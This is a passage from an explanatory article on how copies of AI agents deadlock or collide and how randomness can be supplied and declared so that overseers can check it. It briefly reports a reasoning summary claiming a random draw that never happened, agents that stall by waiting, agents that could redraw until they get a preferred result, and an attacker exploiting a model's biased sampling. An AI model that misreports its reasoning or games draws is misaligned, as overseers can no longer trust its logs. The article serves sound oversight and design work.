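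Language models may also draw their randomness from an unsuitable source. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, groups of four agents decided without communicating whether to take part in an activity. The target was for one-third to take part. The group's loss was (f − 1/3)^2, where f was the fraction that took part, so independent draws with probability 1/3 would give an average loss of 0.056. The agents were not told to choose randomly, but in some conditions each agent's prompt included an identifier for that agent.

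GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to take part if the identifier's numerical value fell in the lowest third of its range. When each agent had a separate random identifier, this worked about as well as independent draws. When all four agents received the same identifier, they made the same choice in 91% of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini groups, compared with about 20% expected from independent draws. The loss rose to 3.5 to 3.8 times the loss from independent draws.

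Even distinct identifiers could cause trouble. One common type begins with the time of creation, so identifiers created in the same millisecond share their leading digits. Their values all fell in the lowest third, and more than 90% of the agents took part. The shared digits would not have mattered if the agents had been able to sort the identifiers as a group, because sorting requires only that they differ.

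The models were far more reliable when the software made the draw. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a private random number, and in all 768 answers, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash took part exactly when their number was below 1/3. But the agents could not see one another's numbers, so the number taking part still varied by chance. If all four agents had seen all the numbers and only the one with the lowest had taken part, the fraction taking part, f, would always have been 1/4. The loss would have been 0.007, one-eighth of the loss with independent draws.

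## Whether today's AI agents fail in this way

Angluin's theorem applies to identical processors, but language-model agents are seldom identical. They usually sample their answers, their prompts often give them names, and their histories differ after a few steps. A team of copies can also fail for reasons unrelated to symmetry, such as too much caution. If symmetry causes a failure, the copies should do worse than agents that act at random, and improve when something makes them different.

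### Language models as dining philosophers

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests copies of a language model on the dining philosophers problem. At each step, every agent sees what it holds and whether the two forks beside it are free. It can lift the left fork, lift the right fork, put down whatever it holds, or wait. An agent that gets both forks eats, and the software then returns the forks to the table. The prompt includes the agent's name and three goals, which are to avoid deadlock, maximize the group's meals and distribute them fairly.

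In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1. When three agents acted at the same time, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 95% of episodes, and in every episode when neighbors could exchange messages. They concluded that language models struggle to coordinate when they act simultaneously, because they reason alike, and that communication does not solve the problem.

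That version did not compare the models with random play. The second version does, and adds two more models. With three agents, random play also deadlocks about 60% of the time, so Hasan and BusiReddyGari dropped this setting from the main results. The table below gives the second version's results for five agents, as percentages of 20 or 30 episodes. The 95% interval is a range of true rates that fit the result.

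| Player | Deadlock, all act at once | 95% interval | Deadlock, one acts at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 11.2–46.9 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0 | 34.2–74.2 | 60.0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0 | 48.1–85.5 | 25.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7 | 59.1–88.2 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0 | 74.4–96.5 | 0 |
| Random play | 13.3 | 5.3–29.7 | 0 |

When all the agents acted at once, four of the five models deadlocked clearly more often than random play did. The fifth, GPT-5.2, deadlocked in 5 of 20 episodes, compared with 4 of 30 for random play, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

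The standard deadlock in this game is symmetric. Every agent holds exactly one fork, and there are as many forks as agents, so no fork is free. This is possible only if all the agents hold their left forks or all hold their right forks. If one agent held its left fork while its right-hand neighbor held a right fork, the fork between them would be free.

This also explains why small tables are harder. If each agent chose a side by flipping a fair coin, the probability that all of them would choose the same side would be 1/4 at a table of three, 1/16 at a table of five, and 1/512 at a table of ten. With ten agents, the deadlock rate fell to 10% for Gemini and 16.7% for Llama, and random play never deadlocked in 30 episodes.

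In one transcript, three copies of GPT-5.2 each see two free forks. All three decide that a consistent order will help and lift the right fork. But "right fork first" makes every agent reach to the same side, unlike Dijkstra's order, which numbers the forks.

Under the rules in the first version, an episode ends as soon as every agent holds one fork, before any agent can put its fork down. Lehmann and Rabin's philosophers, who put down a fork and choose a side again at random, would count as deadlocked whenever they all picked up the fork on the same side. The deadlock rates therefore measure how often agents reach this position, but not whether they would have stayed there.

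Episodes that run out of time without progress also count as deadlocks, which accounts for Claude's 60% deadlock rate when the agents acted one at a time. In those episodes, no agent held two forks and none put a fork down. Claude chose to wait in about 36% of its actions, compared with 11% for Gemini in the same setting. Symmetry is a poor explanation because an agent that acts later can see which of its forks an earlier agent has taken. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute the result to a habit of waiting, and they found a milder form of it in Grok.

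Finally, when two agents reach for the same fork, the one with the lower number gets it. This rule gives the agents a fixed ranking they did not have to work out. The rule cannot prevent the standard deadlock, because when all the agents reach for the fork on the same side, no two reach for the same fork.

### Changes that ended the deadlocks

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried several changes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most. All results in this table are for five agents acting at once.

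| Change | Deadlock (%) | 95% interval | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 74.4–96.5 | 0.15 |
| Prompt without the goals | 100.0 | 83.9–100.0 | 0.00 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 85.0 | 64.0–94.8 | 0.15 |
| Memory of the last five steps | 90.0 | 69.9–97.2 | 0.27 |
| One round of messages | 86.7 | 70.3–94.7 | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0.0 | 0.0–16.1 | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5.0 | 0.9–23.6 | 0.53 |
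| Advice to predict the neighbors | 5.0 | 0.9–23.6 | 0.59 |
| "Symmetry-breaking" prompt | 0.0 | 0.0–16.1 | 0.28 |
| Fixed order by number | 0.0 | 0.0–16.1 | 0.73 |

The fixed order is the clearest test of symmetry. Even-numbered agents must reach for the right fork first and odd-numbered agents for the left, so they can no longer all hold the fork on the same side. Deadlock disappeared, and every episode had the same rate of meals, which works out to 22 meals in 30 steps. An overseer could check a log of an episode against the rule step by step. However, the meals were unevenly distributed, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 1 means equal shares.

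The agents had names in every condition, so they were never strictly symmetric, but they had no rule for using the names. *Theory of Scene* similarly found that its Leader and Follower labels did not help agents without suitable instructions.

The paper describes its "symmetry-breaking" prompt inconsistently, in one place as an instruction to randomize when reaching for a fork and in another as containing an asymmetric rule that makes philosopher 0 miss some meals. The prompt printed in the appendix advises every agent not to always grab a fork immediately, to sometimes wait for a turn or two, and to act after a long wait. It contains no probabilities, no random numbers and no special rule for philosopher 0.

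Any irregularity in the waiting must therefore have come from token sampling or from the agents' names and positions. That was enough to avoid deadlock in 20 episodes, though the interval allows for a true deadlock rate as high as 16%. Waiting was the slowest of the changes that worked. The experiment does not show how a deliberate random draw would perform.

The advice to predict the neighbors was also the same for every copy, so it could not have made deterministic copies with equivalent views act differently. It probably helped because the copies sampled different predictions, and because it suggested waiting when everyone seemed likely to grab.

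Yuan and colleagues saw a similar effect when they had two agents predict each other before choosing targets. When each target needed only one agent, the success rate rose from 40.7% to 72.7%, even though only about 30% of the predictions were right. When each target needed both agents, the success rate fell from 96.7% to 86.7%. Wrong predictions sent the agents in different directions, which helped only when they had to separate.

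Memory made no detectable difference, which is expected if the copies remember the same failures. A single round of messages did not help Gemini either. In the first version's experiments, messages reached neighbors one step late, and agents did what they had announced only 29% to 44% of the time. Several rounds of discussion before each action worked, but required four to five times as many calls to the model.

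In the second version, Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the apparent gap in the models' capabilities is a property of the protocol around them. This is well supported for Gemini 2.5 Flash, because adding one paragraph to the prompt ended the deadlocks. They did not try these prompts on the other four models, and Claude's excessive waiting may need a different remedy.

### A standoff between driverless cars

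Driverless cars from one company also run similar software and have to share narrow streets. On December 6, 2025, three Waymo cars blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco. KGO's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) describes a video in which two of the cars seem to have hit each other and a third, coming the other way, has stopped. KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* adds that a man in a yellow vest came out to the cars.

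A Waymo spokesperson confirmed the incident and said it happened during a multi-point turn on the congested street, according to California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*. Two cars had stopped after an apparent collision, and the third could not get past them. The blockage was real, but it is not a good example of symmetric agents waiting for each other. A rule about who goes first might have prevented the contact, but it would not have cleared the street afterward.

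The 2024 video of two Waymo cars hesitating at a narrow passage looks more like a symmetric deadlock, but the video cannot show why each car waited or whether they would have separated without help.

### Copies that have to choose differently

Agents can block each other in the dining philosophers problem, and in simpler games they duplicate each other's choices. Sinishaw and colleagues tested models in two-player games, where a score of 0 matches the benchmark equilibrium. Several open models scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose different actions. One of them, Gemma 3 12B, did well in games that rewarded choosing the same action.

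In these games, each copy of the model returned a probability for every action, and Sinishaw and colleagues computed the expected payoff from the two sets of probabilities. The models did not have to make a random draw, so a model with biased sampling could still write "half and half" and score 0. Biased sampling therefore cannot explain the low scores.

In the two-task game, if each copy chooses the first task with probability p, the copies choose different tasks with probability 2p(1 − p), which gives a score of 4p(1 − p) − 1. A score of −0.5 means that both copies favor the same task, each choosing it with a probability of about 85%. The actual scores are averages over games with two to ten actions, but they show the same strong preference for a common choice.

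GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the two commercial models that did far better, scored at least 0.86 in these games. In the two-task game, a score of 0.86 would mean that the agents chose different tasks 93% of the time, which copies with identical inputs cannot do.

Sinishaw and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether the copies had different inputs. They write that they queried the copies "as Players 1 and 2", but they also attribute the collisions to the lack of a player index. They do not print the prompts, but each copy received a payoff table and an instruction to maximize its own reward. In games with unequal payoffs, a copy cannot follow this instruction without knowing which of the two payoffs in each cell is its own. The copies therefore probably knew which player they were, and the rule "Player 1 takes the first action, Player 2 the second" would have solved the game.

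If so, Angluin's theorem does not explain the smaller models' collisions, because these models had a way to differ and did not use it, like the philosophers who had names but no rule. The failures still matter to anyone who deploys such models, but a better prompt might fix them.

The same study also tested teams of two or three interchangeable agents, but left out the commercial models because of the cost. With three actions to choose from, nearly all the open models scored below the benchmark in nearly every type of team game. Some of these games required teammates to spread out, while other games required them to act alike, so symmetry cannot explain all the low scores.

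*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) reports an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues that paired each of 16 models with a copy of itself. When players earned more by choosing different options, the copies still chose the same option 27% of the time, compared with 4% for pairs of humans.

Yuan and colleagues tested more directly whether it matters that the agents are copies. They had pairs of agents divide targets under six existing prompting methods. Some pairs were two copies of Qwen3.5-35B, some were two copies of Gemma-4-26B, and some were one of each. The mixed pairs did better than both kinds of copied pairs under five of the six methods. With a prompt that asked agents to infer their teammate's intentions, the mixed pairs succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 69% for the Qwen pairs and 63% for the Gemma pairs.

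But when agents simply chose the most useful action, the mixed pair did only slightly better, succeeding in 53% of runs compared with 41% and 49% for the copies. Two different models can both go for the first target on a list. Two copies of another model, GPT-OSS-20B, succeeded in 93% of runs with the same simple prompt, but in only 83% when every target needed both agents, a task that the Gemma pair always completed. Whether copies separate or stay together thus depends partly on the model.

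A model can also recognize the symmetry and still fail to escape it. In a game used by Hayler and colleagues, two players must choose the same one of five levers, but each sees the levers numbered differently. After each attempt, each player sees which lever the other chose. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that if both players moved to the other's lever, they would keep swapping, so exactly one should move. It proposed that each player start with lever 1, then move if the partner's lever has a higher number than its own, and otherwise stay. But each player starts on the lever it sees as number 1, so if their first choices differ, both see a higher number on the other's lever and both move.

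The rule fails if both players use it. Unless they start on the same lever, each sees the other's lever as higher than 1, so both move and swap levers. Each player then sees its partner on lever 1, which is lower than its own, so both stay there forever.

### The El Farol bar

Many agents share a resource with limited capacity, such as a server or a power supply. The standard model of this situation is the El Farol problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur introduced. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes the original version, in which people decide each week whether to go to a bar in Santa Fe that is pleasant unless it is crowded. They cannot consult each other and know only past attendance. Any forecast they all share will be wrong, because if everybody expects an empty bar, everybody goes.

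In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran this game with groups of three or four language models. Each agent chose to go or stay, knowing the number of players, the capacity and the recent attendance. A round was overloaded if more agents went than the capacity allowed.

For comparison, Mori and Johnson used agents that each go with probability C/N, where C is the number of places and N is the number of agents, so that average attendance equals capacity. With three agents and one place, each goes with probability 1/3. The probability that nobody goes is (2/3)^3 = 8/27, and the probability that exactly one goes is 3 × (1/3) × (2/3)^2 = 12/27, so the probability of overload is the remaining 7/27, or 25.9%. With four agents and two places, each goes with probability 1/2. Exactly three agents go in four of the 16 equally likely outcomes, and all four go in one, so the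 probability of overload is 5/16, or 31.25%.

With four agents and two places at the bar, small models overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds and large models in 72.5%. The small models were GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. The large ones were GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable agents can do worse because they reason alike and make the same choices.

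However, the calibrated coins serve a different goal from the one in the prompts, which was for each agent to maximize its own points. An agent earned a point if it went and the bar was not overloaded, or if it stayed away and the bar was overloaded. Otherwise, it lost a point. With four agents and two places, going earned a point only if at most one of the other three went, and staying away earned a point only if all three went.

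Suppose everyone goes with the same probability p. Going and staying are equally good when (1 − p)^3 + 3p(1 − p)^2 = p^3, which gives a p of about 0.65. At that probability, the bar is overloaded in about 57% of rounds. Agents that randomized perfectly and independently, and cared only about their own points, would therefore overload the bar slightly more often than the small models did. Mori and Johnson say they chose their baseline for the safety of the system rather than for individual payoffs. It is a fair baseline for comparing safety, but overload above 31.25% is not by itself a sign that copies are acting alike.

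The gap between large and small models is also hard to interpret, because the runs differed in other ways. They lasted between 30 and 100 rounds. In some, the software flipped the agent's final choice with probability 0.15, while others relied on sampling at temperature 0.7. The prompts also gave agents personalities, which could differ between runs. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that these differences may explain part of the gap.

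The agents' personalities had a large effect on how often the bar was overloaded. In games with one place and three agents, all using large models, it was overloaded in 25% of rounds when every agent was risk-averse, 70% when they were contrarian, 81% when they followed trends, and 89% when they were optimists. If each agent decided by flipping a fair coin, the rate would be 50%, which is also the equilibrium rate under the points system.

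Giving every agent the same prompt partly explains this, but the agents' choices were nearly uncorrelated. Mori and Johnson's measure of diversity runs from 1, when choices are perfectly correlated, to 3, when they are uncorrelated, and all four groups scored between 2.88 and 2.98. The optimists overloaded the bar mostly because each of them went too often. Agents that chose independently at random, with the same high probability of going, would have overloaded it too.

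Some of the figures also conflict. With two places, an overloaded round involves at least three of the four agents, so an overload rate of 72.5% means the average agent took part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds. But Mori and Johnson classify 19 of the 20 large-model agents from the four-agent runs as a type that took part in an overload in only 20.6% of rounds on average. Even if the other 23 agents of that type had never taken part in one, the 19 could have averaged at most 46%, which is still too low. If these figures describe the same runs, at least one of them is wrong. The experiment shows that language models can manage a shared resource badly, but it is weak evidence that symmetry is the cause.

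### Newer models in a crowd

An experiment by Ezaki and colleagues from the second half of 2026 gives clearer evidence. Copies of GPT-6 Sol nearly always made the same choice when they shared an identifier, but not when each had its own random identifier, so symmetry explains most of their failure to choose differently.

Chong and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in the Minority Game, a simplified version of the El Farol problem. In each round, 11 agents choose side A or side B. Those on the less popular side win a point and the others lose one. The agents have no names. Every prompt shows which side won each of the last three rounds, and the prompts differ only in the agent's own score and its choices and payoffs from those rounds.

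If all 11 agents flip fair coins, each loses about 0.25 points per round on average, because the losing side is always larger. Eleven copies of the smaller model lost 0.26 points each, about the same as with coins. Eleven copies of the larger model lost 0.40 each. They often crowded onto the same side, and the variance of the difference between the two sides was 2.6 times what fair coins would produce.

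Both groups consisted of copies with nearly identical prompts, sampled at a temperature of 1. The choices of the smaller model's copies were almost uncorrelated, while those of the larger model's copies had a correlation of between 0.16 and 0.25. So being copies was not enough to make agents herd. The larger model seems to have had a more definite rule for reading the recent results, which its copies applied at the same time.

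A rule of this kind can be useful when few others follow it. A single copy of the larger model among ten of the smaller one earned 0.11 points more per round than the others, although the difference is within the margin of error. With two or three copies, the advantage was gone. With six, they earned 0.33 points less than the five smaller agents. Six agents are a majority of 11, so whenever the same rule leads them all to choose the same side, they all lose. This would happen even if the rule had nothing to do with what the other agents were doing.

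The study is a pilot with one pair of models, one to three runs per condition, and the larger model set to a low level of reasoning. It did not include the strongest models of late 2026. But the comparison with coin flips supports symmetry as the explanation more clearly here than in the El Farol experiment, because flipping fair coins is an equilibrium of the Minority Game.

Chong and colleagues also tried to separate the copies by giving each agent a private random number between 0 and 1 in every round. The prompt allowed agents to use the number however they liked or ignore it. With six copies of the larger model, the correlation between them fell from 0.25 to 0.09, but they still earned 0.24 points less than the smaller agents in the one run that tested this. The simplest rule would be to choose side A whenever the number was below one half. The larger model's choices matched that rule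 in 58% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

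## Whether language models can randomize when told to

A designer who wants the two copies in the web-shop example to choose at random might write "choose the login page or the payment page with equal probability" in their prompts. Language models usually understand this instruction but fail to follow it.

### Sampling tokens and sampling actions

To flip a fair coin through token sampling, the model has to give "login" and "payment" equal probability when it writes its answer. Actions also don't always correspond one-to-one with tokens, as Gu, De and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*. "Move left" and "move right" begin with the same token, so the model chooses between them only at a later token.

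Reasoning adds another difficulty, because once a model writes "I'll take the login page" partway through, its final answer is almost certain. Any randomness has to come from the earlier tokens, and nothing ties their probabilities to the odds the designer wanted. In one example from Gu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly reasons that each of ten digits has a 1/10 chance, then just picks 7. In another, a summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning describes an internal random number generator that returned 3, but the model answers 8. The model had no such generator, so an overseer who relied on the summary would be misled into thinking a random draw had taken place.

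### How far the choices are from random

Gu and colleagues asked models for one random value per call, with no memory between calls, and collected 1,024 values for each of three tasks. The models had to pick a digit from 0 to 9, a number anywhere between 0 and 1, or a number from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve). A goodness-of-fit test gave a p-value for each task, which is the probability that a perfect sampler would miss the target distribution by at least as much. Researchers usually count a p-value below 0.05 as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Pro and two Qwen3 models failed all three tasks by this standard, and their highest p-value was about 2 × 10^−42.

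Such a p-value rules out correct sampling but doesn't measure the size of the error, which was sometimes extreme. With its reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B answered 42 every time it had to pick a number from 1 to 100. Word order also affected the choices. Models favored the third word, "up", in the list "left, right, up, down, fire", but favored the third and fourth words, "left" and "right", when the list began "up, down, left, right".

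Raising the temperature flattens the token probabilities, but Gu and colleagues found that the samples still failed the test at every setting they tried from 0 to 2. The samples also failed between 2.5 and 10, where the models often could not put their answer in the required format.

Part of the problem seems to come from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. With reasoning off, the base version of OLMo 3 7B gave each digit a probability between 5.7% and 13.6%, while the post-trained version gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%. Two copies of the base model would pick the same digit 10.7% of the time, close to the ideal 10%, compared with 51% for two copies of the post-trained model.

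Gu and colleagues also show how an attacker can exploit such a bias. A model acts as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers on each request, and the prompt tells it to select each with equal probability. An attacker who has watched the patrol attacks the server it inspects least. If the patrol inspects that server with probability m, the attack succeeds with probability 1 − m. Since m can be at most 1/4, the attacker succeeds at least 75% of the time, and the rate is that low only if the patrol inspects all four servers equally often. Gemini 3 Flash inspected its least favored server 3.4% of the time, which gives the attacker a success rate of 96.6%. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the rate was 99.9%.

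Newer models have the same weakness. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open models, though not the strongest models of late 2026. Each prompt named two letters and gave the probability with which the model should choose each one. The test used nine probabilities, from 1/100 to 99/100. When the two letters' probabilities were unequal, Haiku and Gemini chose the likelier letter every time, and Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. Reasoning raised the average error of one open model, Qwen3.8 27B, from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points.

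Some of the algorithms described earlier would fail if agents always chose the more likely option. In Itai and Rodeh's election, each of five processors volunteers with probability 1/5. Such agents would never volunteer, so the election would never end.

### Collisions between biased copies

If two copies each choose the login page with probability p, they collide with probability p^2 + (1 − p)^2, which is 0.82 when p is 0.9. At that bias they need 5.6 attempts on average to separate, compared with two if they used fair coins, and there is a 14% chance that they still haven't separated after ten independent attempts.

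When Foster asked for an even split, Luna chose the letter named in the instruction 84% of the time and Haiku 63%. By the formula, two copies of Luna would collide at least 73% of the time and two copies of Haiku at least 53%. These are minimums because each share is an average over 12 versions of the prompt, and opposite preferences in different versions partly cancel out. Gemini averaged 51%, but it chose the named letter 35% of the time when that letter came first in the list and 67% when it came second, so two copies with the same list would collide about 55% of the time.

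The most extreme case comes from a game in which nobody told the models to randomize. Gemma 4 31B chose the first option on the list in all 1,440 replies, so two copies with the same prompt would have collided every time. The totals still split exactly in half, as a fair coin's might, because Foster put each option first equally often.

Memory can bring a model's totals closer to the requested split without making its choices random. Foster had each model make ten choices in a row while it could see its earlier ones. When the requested split was even, five of the six models chose the named letter between 49% and 55% of the time, but they switched letters between consecutive choices 80% to 99% of the time. If two copies have just collided and each switches with probability s, they collide again with probability s^2 + (1 − s)^2, which is 0.68 at s = 0.8 and 0.98 at s = 0.99. This comes close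 to the livelock in which both copies switch tasks after every collision. Foster's models had no partner, however, and a model that knows about the collision might behave differently.

Asking for many values at once is also of limited use. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models on 15 distributions, with 1,000 values for each. When each value came from a separate call, ten models failed on every distribution and the eleventh passed on one. When a model wrote all the values in a single reply, the best model passed on six distributions and the median model on one. Gu and colleagues found that some such lists repeated every ten values, and that the first values of separate lists were biased. Two copies of a model that each wrote a list of random choices in advance would therefore tend to start their lists the same way.

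### Randomness from inside the model

*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025), from Sakana AI, describes a method that changes only the prompt. The model first writes a random string, then computes its choice from the string. Models often do this by adding up the characters' numerical codes, dividing by the number of options and taking the remainder. If the string is "k7Q", the codes are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. With two options, the remainder is 1, so the agent might take the payment page.

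The sum can be much closer to random than the characters are. Suppose that each character's code is odd with probability 0.6, independently of the others. For a string of n characters, the probability that the sum is odd differs from 1/2 by 0.2^n/2. With ten characters, the difference is less than one in ten million.

Misaki and Akiba measured the error as the Jensen–Shannon divergence multiplied by 1,000, where 0 is a perfect match. For a coin with a 30% chance of heads, GPT-4o scored 117.28 without the method, the same as choosing tails every time, and 9.59 with it. DeepSeek-R1 improved from 69.58 to 1.51, about as good as an ordinary pseudo-random generator, which scored 1.93. The method also let a model break even, on average, at rock-paper-scissors against ten programs built to exploit patterns. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters may be unable to do the arithmetic the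 method requires.

The weak point is the string, because two copies that write the same string make the same choice, however well they do the arithmetic. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began its "random" strings with the same eight characters, and that Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 characters available. Identical copies running at temperature zero would also write the same string if nothing else made their outputs vary.

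Guo and colleagues therefore have the model write two strings and compare them character by character. Each comparison gives a 1 if the first string's character has the higher code and a 0 otherwise. If both strings have the same biases, either character is equally likely to be higher, so the biases cancel except in ties, which always give a 0. If 10% of comparisons are ties, a 1 comes up 45% of the time. In one test, Qwen3.5-9B had to write multiple-choice questions with the correct answer spread evenly over four positions. It put the answer in position C 63.9% of the time when simply told to spread the answers, 37.6% with one string and 24.7% with two.

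Guo and colleagues warn against using their method for security or where money is directly at stake, because an adversary who knows the prompt may be able to predict the strings. That would rule it out for the server patrol. An overseer can check the arithmetic in the log, but not whether the model chose the strings to produce a particular result.

Training can correct a model's probabilities directly. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, produce groups of answers, then rewarded answers that appeared too rarely in the group and penalized those that appeared too often. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, the model's probability of heads fell from 67.8% to 4.1%, which is still about eight times the target. On types of distribution not seen in training, the method removed 36% of the error, compared with 19% for the best method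 without training. It is unclear how well this would work on a large model that reasons before answering.

### Randomness from outside

Verbalized rejection sampling divides the work between a program and the model. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Flipping Against All Odds* after finding that rewording the prompt or asking for more reasoning helped some models but not others. It works as follows:

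1. A program proposes a 1 or a 0 by flipping a fair coin.
2. The prompt tells the model the target probabilities, how the program made the proposal, and what the proposal is.
3. The model accepts or rejects the proposal. If it rejects it, the program flips again.

Suppose the answer should be 1 a quarter of the time. The model should accept every 0 and a third of the 1s. Out of 12 proposals, it would accept six 0s and two 1s on average, so a quarter of the answers would be 1s. If it accepted half of the 1s instead, it would accept three of them, and a third of the answers would be 1s. An error of 17 percentage points in the model's acceptance rate for 1s would become an error of 8 points in the result.

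Xiao and colleagues tested this on 101 target probabilities from 0 to 1. The average error of Llama 3.1 70B fell from 19.6 percentage points to 6.0, and in most tests on four models the error fell by more than half. When they fixed the proposal at 1 to remove the outside randomness and measure the effect of the prompt alone, the average error was 11.7 points, so the program's coin accounted for a large part of the improvement. When the target is a fair coin, the model should accept every proposal, so the result is the program's coin flip. In the two-task example, a designer could use that flip directly.

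A model can also convert a supplied random number into a choice. Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the number 0.639 and a list of seven colors. The model multiplied 0.639 by 7 to get about 4.5, rounded down to 4, and chose purple, the color in position 4 counting from zero. This calculation is deterministic, so an overseer who has the number can repeat it. When given such a number, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the goodness-of-fit test for digits, and those with at least 8 billion also passed for the Gaussian distribution. Ezaki and colleagues' agents were similarly reliable when the software gave them private random numbers.

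Foster instead offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The errors in the table are in percentage points, averaged over the nine stated probabilities. The last column shows how often each model used the tool in a game where it needed to randomize but wasn't told to.

| Model | Error without tool | Error with tool | Used tool in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | Nearly always |
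| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 38% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 62% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 94% |

A model that always chose the more likely letter, and split evenly when the probabilities were equal, would have an average error of 15.4 points. Without the tool, all six models did slightly worse than such a model would. With the tool, they were about as accurate as perfect random draws, which would still show an error of about 2.5 points for the first three models and 1.3 for the others because the number of trials was limited.

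In the game, one player wins more when the two players' choices match, and the other wins more when they differ. Raising the first player's prize for one option should not change how often that player chooses it in equilibrium, because a predictable player loses to an opponent who adapts. But without the tool, all six models chose the option with the largest prize at least 95% of the time. The usage figures in the table come from versions with a raised prize, and Gemini's is for the largest one. Some models worked out the right probabilities in their reasoning but then argued for a single choice. Even with the tool available, an opponent who knew a model's pattern of choices could earn 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium against four of the six models, though not detectably more against Haiku or Luna. When the right probabilities are known, Foster suggests giving the model both the probabilities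 and the tool.

Letting a model write its own code for the draw is riskier. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models run Python, and the models called its standard random number function, usually without setting a seed. The results still repeated from run to run, possibly because the environment itself fixed the seed. Telling the models to seed the generator with the current time helped, but the Gemini 2.5 models did not always do it, and draws made at nearly the same moment could still be biased. Code that sets a fixed seed, as programmers often do to make results reproducible, also repeats its draws, so copies that run it always collide.

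Having the model pick a new seed for each run does not solve this, because models favor certain seeds just as they favor certain numbers. Gu and colleagues suggest giving models a sampler that keeps its state between calls. If all the copies share one sampler, each request gets the next value in a single sequence, and no copy has to choose a seed.

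## Stating what randomness is allowed and limiting its effects

When software makes a random draw, an overseer can know the exact odds. This allows for *declared randomness*, which means an agent is authorized to make a random choice whose place, source and probabilities are written down in advance.

Even if random choice were banned, token sampling and server timing would still make agents vary, with odds that nobody had recorded. A written specification lists the options an agent may choose among at random, so the agent can attribute a choice to chance only if that choice was listed. In the web-shop example, a copy that edits the payment page cannot give this explanation, because editing was never an option.

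Numbered agents can coordinate by a simple fixed rule, which is an argument against writing a specification of allowed randomness that could itself contain mistakes. But the rule doesn't help unnumbered agents, or machines from many manufacturers that share one channel.

### What a specification has to fix

The table gives a possible specification for the two copies that must test different pages.

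| Item | Entry for the two copies | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Place | One binding draw at the start and one after each collision | An agent redraws until it likes the result |
| Options | Claim the login page or claim the payment page | An agent adds an option, such as editing a page |
| Probabilities | 1/2 each | Both copies favor the same page and collide more often |
| Source | A random number generator in the launching software | The model picks a page and calls it random |
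| Independence | A separate seed for each copy | The copies draw the same values and always collide |
| Repeated failure | After ten collisions, a person assigns the pages | Unlucky copies keep colliding with no deadline |

The draw has to be binding because otherwise an agent that wants the payment page could redraw until it got it. Even with a fair coin, it would succeed within five draws 97% of the time.

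The source of randomness needs a more specific description than "random". A 1994 submission to IEEE, the engineering body that sets Ethernet and Wi-Fi standards, proposed a particular random number generator for Wi-Fi devices. It pointed out that a generator, such as a simple counter, can take a very long time to repeat itself and still be useless.

### Safety on every draw

The central rule is that safety properties must hold on every draw, and only liveness properties may depend on chance. A designer can test a specification against this rule by supposing that an opponent, rather than chance, picks the result of each draw. In the web-shop example, the opponent can make the copies collide but cannot put both on the payment page, because the software refuses both claims when they match. For the same reason, a biased coin, a rigged coin or two copies with the same seed can waste attempts but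 cannot break the safety property.

Every option on the list must be acceptable even if the agent draws it every time, because an unlikely option can still come up over many draws. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing a test that deletes customer records, it has a 63% chance of deleting some over 1,000 draws.

Deadlines need an extra rule because they are safety properties that coin flips cannot guarantee. In the table, the software counts collisions and calls a person after the tenth, so the copies never make more than ten attempts.

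Some uses of randomness don't fit the rule. When a security patrol inspects one of four servers at random, the protection depends on the probabilities, so a biased draw helps the attacker. In such cases, the specification must treat the probabilities as a requirement.

### Ethernet's backoff rule

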